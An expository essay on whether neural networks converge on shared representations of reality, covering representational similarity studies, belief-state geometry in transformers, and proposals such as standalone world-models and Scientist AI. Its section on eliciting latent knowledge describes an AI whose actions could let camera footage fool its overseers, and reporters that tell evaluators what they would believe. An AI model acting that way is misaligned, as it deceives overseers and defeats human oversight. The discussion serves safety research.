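A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its *representation* of the input, and it usually gives similar inputs similar lists. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that as networks improve, their representations converge on "a shared statistical model of reality". They don't expect the numbers themselves to match, only the pattern of similarities between inputs. They compared vision networks with language models as follows:

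1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, each with a caption.
2. Give the pictures to the vision network and the captions to the language model, and record the representations.
3. For each picture, find the ten other pictures with the closest representations. Do the same for its caption among the captions.
4. Count how many of the ten are the same items in both cases, and divide by ten.
5. Average the result over all 1,024 items.

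Identical neighbours would score 1, and neighbours picked at random would score about 0.01 (10/1,023). Language models that were better at predicting text tended to score higher with vision networks, but the highest score was only about 0.16, meaning that fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the score, so part of the gap probably comes from what captions leave out.

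They also compared 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs of places. Networks that did well on more of 19 test tasks had representations more similar to one another.

Even a perfect score would support only the uniqueness claim, not the privilege claim. Suppose one network represents the mass on the spring by its position and velocity, and another by the difference and sum of those two numbers. All distances between states are √2 times as large in the second network, so each state has the same nearest neighbours in both, and the networks get a perfect score of 1.

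Huh and colleagues also explain why convergence might happen. They imagine a world of separate events, each of which produces its own picture and its own phrase. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the corresponding phrases do. Some training methods make the similarity between two inputs *a* and *b* equal, up to a constant, to

log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))]

which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If red and orange each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 4%, the ratio is 0.04/0.01 = 4, whether a network sees the colours or reads their names. The two networks should therefore learn the same similarities. In a test on real data, similarities between colours came out roughly the same from photographs, from language models and from human perception.

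The argument assumes that the pictures and the text come from the same events, so it can't establish the existence claim. It also requires each picture and phrase to identify its event completely. Huh and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, since a caption omits most of a picture and no picture clearly conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

### How much agreement is chance?

Huh and colleagues compared many layers of one network with many layers of the other and kept the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 48 have 2,304, so larger networks have more chances to match by luck. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for chance agreement. Larger networks still shared more nearest neighbours, but the trend largely disappeared for centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares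 the similarities between all pairs of inputs, including very different ones. Similarly, two maps could give every village the same neighbours but put the countries in different places.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that applying the correction to the best score over many layers can itself remove the trend, and conclude that convergence on the larger pattern remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that such comparisons don't isolate the effect of scale, because the global measures also depend more on the exact geometry. For now, the evidence favours shared neighbourhoods but doesn't settle whether the networks share any larger structure.

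A measure can also overstate agreement. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that agreement becomes almost trivial if we count two representations as the same whenever a linear formula converts one into the other. If each network describes 1,000 inputs with 4,000 numbers per input, such a formula nearly always exists, even if the networks have nothing in common. Newman made a similar objection to Russell, that some relation or other forms a ring among any four objects.

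Networks with similar designs can get high similarity scores without any training. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random starting weights had an average CKA score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The paper attributes the agreement that remains after training to shared architecture and data. A high score alone is therefore poor evidence that models represent the world alike. However, the result doesn't establish that trained models agree for the same reason as random ones, because training may have replaced one kind of similarity with another.

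### Translation without a dictionary

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested agreement more directly by translating between networks. They used text embedding models, which summarise a passage as a list of several hundred numbers. Different models give different lists for the same passage. The researchers trained a translator on lists for a million passages from one model and a million other passages from a second model, so the training data never included both models' lists for the same passage.

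The translator had to produce lists that another network couldn't distinguish from the second model's own. Translating a list there and back had to return roughly the original, and translation had to preserve the distances between passages. Jha and colleagues then tested it on batches of 8,192 new passages. The translated list was closest to the correct passage's list in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. Without translation, the closest list was almost never the correct one when the models came from different families.

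This is much stronger evidence for uniqueness up to translation than a score of 0.16. The translator could succeed only if the two clouds of points had nearly the same distinctive shape, just as someone can match two unlabelled star charts only by recognising the same constellations on both. But both million-passage samples came from one collection of questions and Wikipedia answers, and the method assumes that both models process text in the same language.

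The results were worse when the conditions were less like those. On medical records, translation between models from different families found the right match in 1% to 60% of cases. With CLIP, a model trained partly on images, the figure ranged from 0% to 72%. This may be partly because the translator had trained only on the Wikipedia material. Still, the experiment mainly shows that different networks can turn English text into nearly the same representation, and it provides little evidence about a learner that never reads English.

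### Molecules as strings and as shapes

Scientific networks take more varied inputs. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 of them. Some take a molecule as a string of characters, such as CCO for ethanol, and others take the positions of its atoms in space. On small molecules, these two kinds had more similar representations than the language and vision networks in Huh and colleagues' tests. The better a network predicted the energies of materials, the closer its representation was to that of the best network.

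The task explains part of this trend. The researchers took each representation from the last layer before the output, and networks that compute accurate energies from that layer must have representations that share at least information about energy. But when Edamadaka and colleagues tested materials networks on large molecules unlike their training data, nearly all of them predicted badly but represented almost the same, incomplete information. Networks with the same architecture were the most alike on these molecules, while on familiar materials similarity depended more on the training data than on the architecture. So networks can have very similar representations because they all lack the same information, and comparing the networks only with one another won't reveal this.

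### A process with a known answer

To check representations against the truth, researchers need data whose source they know. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on sequences from processes they had specified themselves. One of their simplest examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. An observer who knows this rule but not the current place in the cycle starts by giving each of the three places a probability of 1/3. The probabilities change with each symbol:

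| Symbols seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is a *belief state*, which we can plot as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. In both the first and last rows, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the two rows give different probabilities for later symbols, so a good predictor has to distinguish them.

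In the main experiment, the process had three hidden states, and its possible belief states formed a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer only to predict the next symbol, then looked for a linear formula that converted 64 numbers from inside the network into the correct beliefs. The formula reproduced the fractal closely, even for sequences they hadn't used to fit it. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the fractal collapsed to a point, so the formula was not flexible enough to produce any shape. For another process, distances inside the network matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between next-symbol forecasts with an R² of only 0.31.

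Two networks can agree and both be wrong, but here the researchers calculated the right answer from the process itself, without looking at any network. Like causal states, that answer describes how best to predict the sequences, not necessarily the mechanism that produced them.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found essentially the same geometry in transformers and in three kinds of recurrent network, which process symbols one at a time. Networks with random weights lacked this geometry, so the agreement came from training. One of the processes that generated the training data would need infinitely many hidden states in an ordinary probabilistic machine, but can be described compactly with a single quantum bit. The networks learned the compact description. An ordinary computer can calculate the same probabilities,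 so this result doesn't mean that anything quantum produced the data.

When researchers know the process that generated the data, they can also detect mistakes that networks share. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on data from a process with five independent parts. Tracking beliefs about every combination of the parts' states takes 242 dimensions, while tracking each part separately takes 10. The trained transformers used about 11. The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones, which linked the beliefs about different parts and made separate tracking less accurate. The networks still began with about 10 dimensions, and with heavy noise they used more only later in training. Comparing these networks early in training would have shown them agreeing on a division that a perfect predictor wouldn't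 use.

The correct representation also depends on what a network can observe. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), an observer who sees everything two interacting agents do can represent its beliefs in about 8 dimensions, but one who misses some of the symbols needs about 22. The earlier source of 0s and 1s behaved similarly when a coarser instrument recorded it. Two networks that receive different observations of the same process could therefore represent it quite differently and both be right.

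### Do the networks only share a human view?

Critics of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis object that most networks have learned from records made by people. Cameras capture the light that human eyes can see, people choose what to photograph, and captions describe the result in human categories. Common image datasets contain dogs and chairs but no quarks. On this view, networks converge on similar representations of the human-scale world as people record it, and a network trained only on quantum simulations might form concepts that people don't have.

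The critics also doubt that pooling data from every scale would produce a single representation, because physicists' theories of different scales don't always join smoothly. Where light rays come to a focus, for instance, ray optics predicts infinite brightness, while wave optics predicts a pattern of fine fringes that ray optics can't describe.

The objection is a good reason not to infer from current networks that all possible observers would agree. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of the hypothesis, on which networks converge on a model of whatever structure generates their observations. For a photo of a dog, that structure includes the dog as well as the camera and the photographer. People decided which light the camera should record, but not how the dog's fur reflects it, so networks that share a human view can still agree about something real.

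Even the scientific networks depend on some of the same human choices. Most of those that take atomic positions as input were trained on energies calculated with versions of one approximation to quantum mechanics. If the approximation is inaccurate for some material, these networks may all be inaccurate for it too.

Proteins are a better test, since people don't write their amino acid sequences. Edamadaka and colleagues found that the representations of networks given protein sequences and networks given three-dimensional protein structures matched nearly twice as strongly as those of the best comparable pairs for small molecules. This is probably because a protein's sequence largely determines how it folds. However, some of these networks had been trained on both sequences and structures, so the two groups were not fully independent.

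*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats brain activity as another partial record of the same world. Brains differ from language models in their senses and design, so a match between the two would show that agreement extends beyond machines. But it wouldn't answer the objection, because the brains are human and people wrote the text the models were trained on.

Networks trained on human text can at least represent patterns that no human text describes. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six language models long strings of the letters F, Q and V generated by 40 hidden processes, 30 of them newly designed. Without further training, the models came to represent the correct belief states, which a linear formula could recover with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Replacing a model's internal belief state with an unrelated one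 made its predictions much worse, which showed that the model was using it. The researchers had selected processes that the models could predict well, so the result doesn't show that such models always do this.

It is harder to show that a network has learned the hidden process when the text is more natural. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) put a hidden variable with eight states into ordinary-looking documents. The trained network tracked an optimal observer's beliefs about the variable, but the R² of this match was only about 0.08 higher than for a control network that had seen the states just as often without learning how each state constrains the next. Most of the match therefore came from recognising the current state.

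### Separating a shared world from shared training

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying them independently. Researchers could simulate two worlds with different hidden variables and record each world with two artificial senses, such as one that registers echoes and one that registers heat. They would then train networks of different designs on separate recordings, with no text or human labels. Two comparisons matter most:

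| What the two networks share | Agreement if the world is responsible | Agreement if training is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| the world, but not the sense or the design | high | low |
| the sense and the design, but not the world | low | high |

In the first comparison, one network would receive recordings of echoes and the other recordings of heat from the same moments. In the second, both would receive the same recordings. The researchers would have to subtract the agreement they found between untrained networks and between randomly matched moments. Because they would know the hidden variables, they could also check which ones both networks represented. A variable that affected both echoes and heat should appear in both networks, while one that affected only heat should appear only in the network that received heat recordings.

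Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Riechers and colleagues varied the type of network but kept the symbols the same, and *Beliefs in feedback* varied what an observer could see of one process. A version with real data could use cameras and sonar devices left running at random spots in a forest. People would still have built the instruments, but nobody would have chosen what to record at each moment or described it in words.

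## What hangs on the answer for an engine meant to discover true structure?

Suppose a company sells an *automated modelling engine*, a program that builds models from data largely on its own, and advertises that the engine discovers the true structure of any system it is applied to. What the company can honestly promise depends on which of the existence, uniqueness and privilege claims are true.

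If the existence claim alone is true, the system has a correct description and the engine might find it. The company could then promise good predictions if the engine searches a set of models that includes a correct one. But a second engine could predict just as well and give an incompatible account of what neither can observe. If even the existence claim is false, there would be no true structure to discover, but the engine could still be useful because Rissanen's method works without a true model.

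If uniqueness is true as well, a correct model from the engine would contain everything in a correct human model of the same system. Suppose the engine describes the mass on the spring by its phase and its amplitude, which is 5. An engineer wants to know whether the mass will hit a wall 4.5 units from the rest point. Neither variable is a position, but the formula *x* = *A* cos *φ* shows that the position would reach 5, so the mass will hit the wall. Uniqueness guarantees that such a formula exists, but the engineer still has to find it before the model can be used to answer the question.

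If the privilege claim is also true, the company could hope to deliver the privileged variables rather than just a correct set. That matters less than it may seem, because the engineer needs the position whether or not it is privileged. Many things people care about, such as who owns a diamond, are unlikely to be privileged variables.

### The shortest description of everything

One research programme relies on all three claims. Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, proposes to build a *standalone world-model*, a description of the world in a symbolic language that people can read, with no agent attached that might pursue its own goals. Ruthenis, who works on AI safety, hopes it would contain enough knowledge to make advanced AI safe. Reading it would be like studying a vast computer program and a new physics textbook at the same time.

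The argument starts from how people understand complicated things. We think of an economy in terms of firms and a firm in terms of its staff, and each step is simple once we have taken the one before. Ruthenis infers that the world itself has such layers, and calls them an "objectively privileged structure". A layered description records shared information only once, so it should be the shortest complete description of the universe. A powerful enough compression program, given enough varied data, would therefore find it.

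To keep the result readable, Ruthenis would measure length in Python. If some alien language suits the universe better, the compression program would have to define that language in Python as briefly as possible. Ruthenis expects those definitions to form a chain of simple steps that a person could follow. Critics doubt that even human knowledge is this readable, since most people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. Ruthenis replies that we can call up concepts such as "cat" and reason with them, and that a machine's model only needs to be that readable.

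Why should the universe have a layered description at all? Ruthenis mainly points to the success of science, but also offers three more speculative reasons:

- Layered histories have shorter descriptions. If simpler universes are more probable, we should expect to live in a layered one.
- An observer who ignores most details fits many detailed histories at once, so a randomly chosen observer is likely to be of this kind. Such observers can survive only where the details don't matter much.
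- A creature is a small part of its world, so its model of the world has to be much smaller than the world. It can survive only if the world is compressible.

A reader objected to the first reason, arguing that simple laws and a starting state already generate the whole history, so adding the higher layers saves nothing. In the Game of Life, for example, a full record of a 200 by 200 grid that starts at random and runs for 1,000 ticks takes 40 million bits, but the rule and the starting grid reproduce it from about 40,000 bits. Gliders will appear, and anyone studying the grid would want to know about them, but mentioning them doesn't shorten the description because the rule produces them anyway.

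Ruthenis answers that the state of a real system may involve numbers with endless digits, and that more of these digits matter as time passes. Predicting 1,000 reports under the doubling rule takes about 1,000 binary digits of the starting number. If reports 501 to 600 are all "below", then digits 501 to 600 of the starting number are all zeros, and "a hundred zeros from place 501" replaces those hundred digits with perhaps twenty bits. A regularity late in the history therefore shortens the description of its beginning.

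This works only if the starting state was unusual. A random number almost never has a hundred zeros in that place, and almost no random grid can be compressed, although random grids regularly produce gliders. So a world can have useful layers that its shortest complete description does not include.

In practice, an engine would receive far less than the complete history of the universe, perhaps a large collection of text. Nobody can compress that text by simulating the world from its beginning, but concepts such as "cat" surely save bits. This makes the plan more plausible as engineering, though it also means the layers would depend on which text the engine received and how much computing power it had. The choice of Python could also determine which of the equivalent models the engine selects.

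If only the existence claim is true, Ruthenis's engine might still produce a compact model that predicts well. But several equally short models could differ about what nobody has observed, and there might be no chain of simple steps from our concepts to any of them. Ruthenis also lists unsolved problems that arise even in a layered world. A glider moves across the grid, so the engine can't define it as a property of any fixed set of cells. The engine also needs many examples to learn what gliders are, but it can't collect them without already recognising gliders.

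### Keeping many theories

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a *Scientist AI* that estimates probabilities and has no goals in the world. One part generates theories about causes. As in Solomonoff's theory of induction, a theory's weight halves with every extra bit it takes to state. A second part answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions instead of choosing one description.

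Suppose that two theories fit the data equally well and the second takes three more bits to state. Their weights are 8/9 and 1/9. The first implies that a new chemical is harmless, and the second gives a 90% chance that it is harmful. The weighted average is a 10% chance of harm, which might be enough to stop someone from releasing the chemical. An engine that kept only the shorter theory would predict no harm.

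The average still depends on the language in which the engine measures each theory's length. In a language where the second theory was three bits shorter than the first, the chance of harm would be 80%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* leaves the choice of language open.

A newer version of the design, in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues' *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), explicitly assumes that at least one candidate model is correct. This goes beyond the existence claim by also assuming that words, mathematics or computer code can express the correct model, and that there is a true probability distribution for it to match. Höltgen and Williamson would dispute that such a distribution exists, at least for data about people.

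The design doesn't require a unique correct model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of two different models, one in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds, and one in which the pounds determine the kilograms. The engine can't tell them apart, but averaging over both does no harm because they make the same predictions.

It also does not need the privilege claim, because its variables are statements in ordinary language. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", to which the engine might assign a probability of 0.05. The 2025 proposal explains levels of description by the engine's limits. Quantum physics covers large molecules in principle, but the calculations would take too long, so an engine would use the approximations of chemistry instead, and those of biology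 for living things. On this account, the best level for predicting something depends partly on who is doing the calculating, and a faster engine could use physics for larger systems.

Scientist AI therefore fares better than a standalone world-model if the existence claim alone is true. But its answers to some questions would never become discoveries. For example, the engine could never learn how heavy each of the two parcels is from weighing them together. It would report this uncertainty, though, and could suggest a remedy, because it is designed to choose experiments by how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty about the theories. If the parcels weigh either 2 and 3 kilograms or 1 and 4, and the engine considers these equally likely, weighing them together again would provide no information, while weighing the first alone on an accurate scale would provide one bit.

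The engine can average only over theories it has found. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare the search to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, and accept that some good theories may go unnoticed. They suggest supplying all existing human theories as candidates, so that the engine would at least not overlook those.

### The diamond in the vault

A Scientist AI would answer questions in our language, but other engines may predict perfectly in terms that nobody can connect to anything they care about. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) made this problem well known in AI safety. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions might let a thief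 take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI presumably has to represent the theft, but its variables may be the positions of atoms or something stranger.

Christiano and colleagues considered training a *reporter*, a program that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can check its answers only in cases they understand, and two different reporters would pass every check. One translates the predictor's variables into human ones, while the other works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when the video would fool the person.

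*Prizes for ELK proposals* assumes that the AI's model and the human's both reflect an underlying reality and that some mapping connects them, which is close to the uniqueness claim. Even if the assumption is true, training has to find that mapping among all the others that agree with it on the checked cases.

Preferring the simpler reporter doesn't reliably help, because the translation may have to get longer as the predictor gets larger, while a simulation of a person stays the same length. Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because an honest reporter distinguishes a diamond from a picture of one. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, gives the counterexample of a reporter that earns the reward by answering at random.

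In the worst case, the best predictor has no variable for anything like a diamond. Christiano and colleagues compared this to receiving the code of a simulation we live in. We could run it and watch ourselves walking around, but we would still have to work out which of its numbers made up a diamond. They thought the right correspondence might be obvious once found, but had no general procedure for recognising it.

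*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) later made part of the problem precise by assuming that each human concept is a weighted sum of the machine's variables. Under that assumption, the ambiguity disappears if the cases that people understand are varied enough. Suppose the machine has one variable for whether the diamond is in the vault and another for whether it is on the screen, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. "The diamond is safe" is some weighted sum of the two. If both variables are 1 in every safe case and 0 in every unsafe one, we learn only that the weights add up to 1. One case of obvious tampering, with the diamond on the screen but not in the vault, shows that the screen variable has weight 0 and the vault variable has weight 1. But a real translation may not be a weighted sum, and people have to catch at least one case of tampering.

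Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a more discouraging result about training methods that judge an AI only by its behaviour and don't favour one highly capable AI over another. Such a method may produce an AI that reports what its evaluator would believe, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, as long as it would make some elsewhere. If the evaluator does make mistakes during training, and the AI can learn to predict them, then every AI that fully succeeds at the training task reports the evaluator's beliefs.

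Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the people use the same variables, so even an engine with exactly our concepts might not report what it had found. The theorem doesn't estimate how likely this failure is, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the inside of the network.

Researchers are still trying to solve the problem. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model with evaluators of different quality, in the hope that it will learn to answer as an ideal evaluator would want. Scientist AI's training data distinguish "someone wrote that the diamond is safe" from "the diamond is safe", and the engine has to include the second among the possible explanations of the first. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the network could contain knowledge that no sentence expresses.

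### What the makers would have to show

A company that claims its engine has discovered something should publish the assumptions it gave the engine: the variables, the building blocks for equations, the instruments and the test for a good model. Other people can then change one assumption at a time and see whether the result still holds, though publishing the assumptions doesn't make them true. Readers should be suspicious of a claim to have made no assumptions. The engine in *A General Theory of Scientific Discovery for AI* (2026) starts without objects, variables or coordinates, but an outside protocol still fixes how often each kind of task counts. If one weather model is better on ordinary days and another is better in storms, the engine's choice between them may depend on that protocol.

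The company should also test predictions about interventions, which can distinguish models that agree on all passive data. Friedl and colleagues cite a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that any AI acting optimally under every change to its environment must have learned the environment's true causal relations. A real test covers only a few changes, so passing it supports only part of a causal model. Interventions also can't rule out a translation of the correct model into other variables. A model of the spring in terms of amplitude and phase predicts the effect of a hammer tap just as well as one in terms of position and velocity, although its rule for the tap is more complicated.

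Success in new conditions is evidence that a model does more than summarise old data. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that answers questions about the weather from one station's reports. When the AI learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed at zero, it should start estimating the wind from the other measurements. An AI that had only learned to repeat the gauge's reading would keep reporting no wind.

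How much such tests prove depends on how the testers choose the conditions. If an engine passes in 59 conditions picked at random from a large pool, the company can be fairly confident that it would fail in less than 5% of the pool, because an engine that failed in 5% would pass all 59 tests only about one time in twenty. But the passes are no evidence about conditions outside the pool. If the testers didn't include a tampered camera, for example, the company still doesn't know whether the engine would report one.

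If engines with different sensors, designs and training data all find the same variable, it probably isn't a product of one instrument. The engines could still share a mistake, as networks trained on the same approximation to quantum mechanics might. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because engines with different sensors may need different variables. Christiano and colleagues also doubted that extra cameras would be enough to protect the diamond, since a clever enough plan might fool all of them. Agreement between sensors is weaker evidence in the vault, where an AI chooses its actions by what the sensors will show, than in astronomy, where the planets being observed don't.

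Independent measurement provides the most direct evidence for a latent variable, because someone observes what was previously only part of a model. Friedl and colleagues use the example of Neptune, which was a latent variable for every astronomer until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, about one degree from the position Le Verrier had calculated. The planets all stay close to one circle around the sky, and a random guess along that circle would come within a degree only about once in 180 tries. But Galle's observation confirmed only that there was a planet in that place, and the orbit Le Verrier had calculated for it was about a fifth too large.
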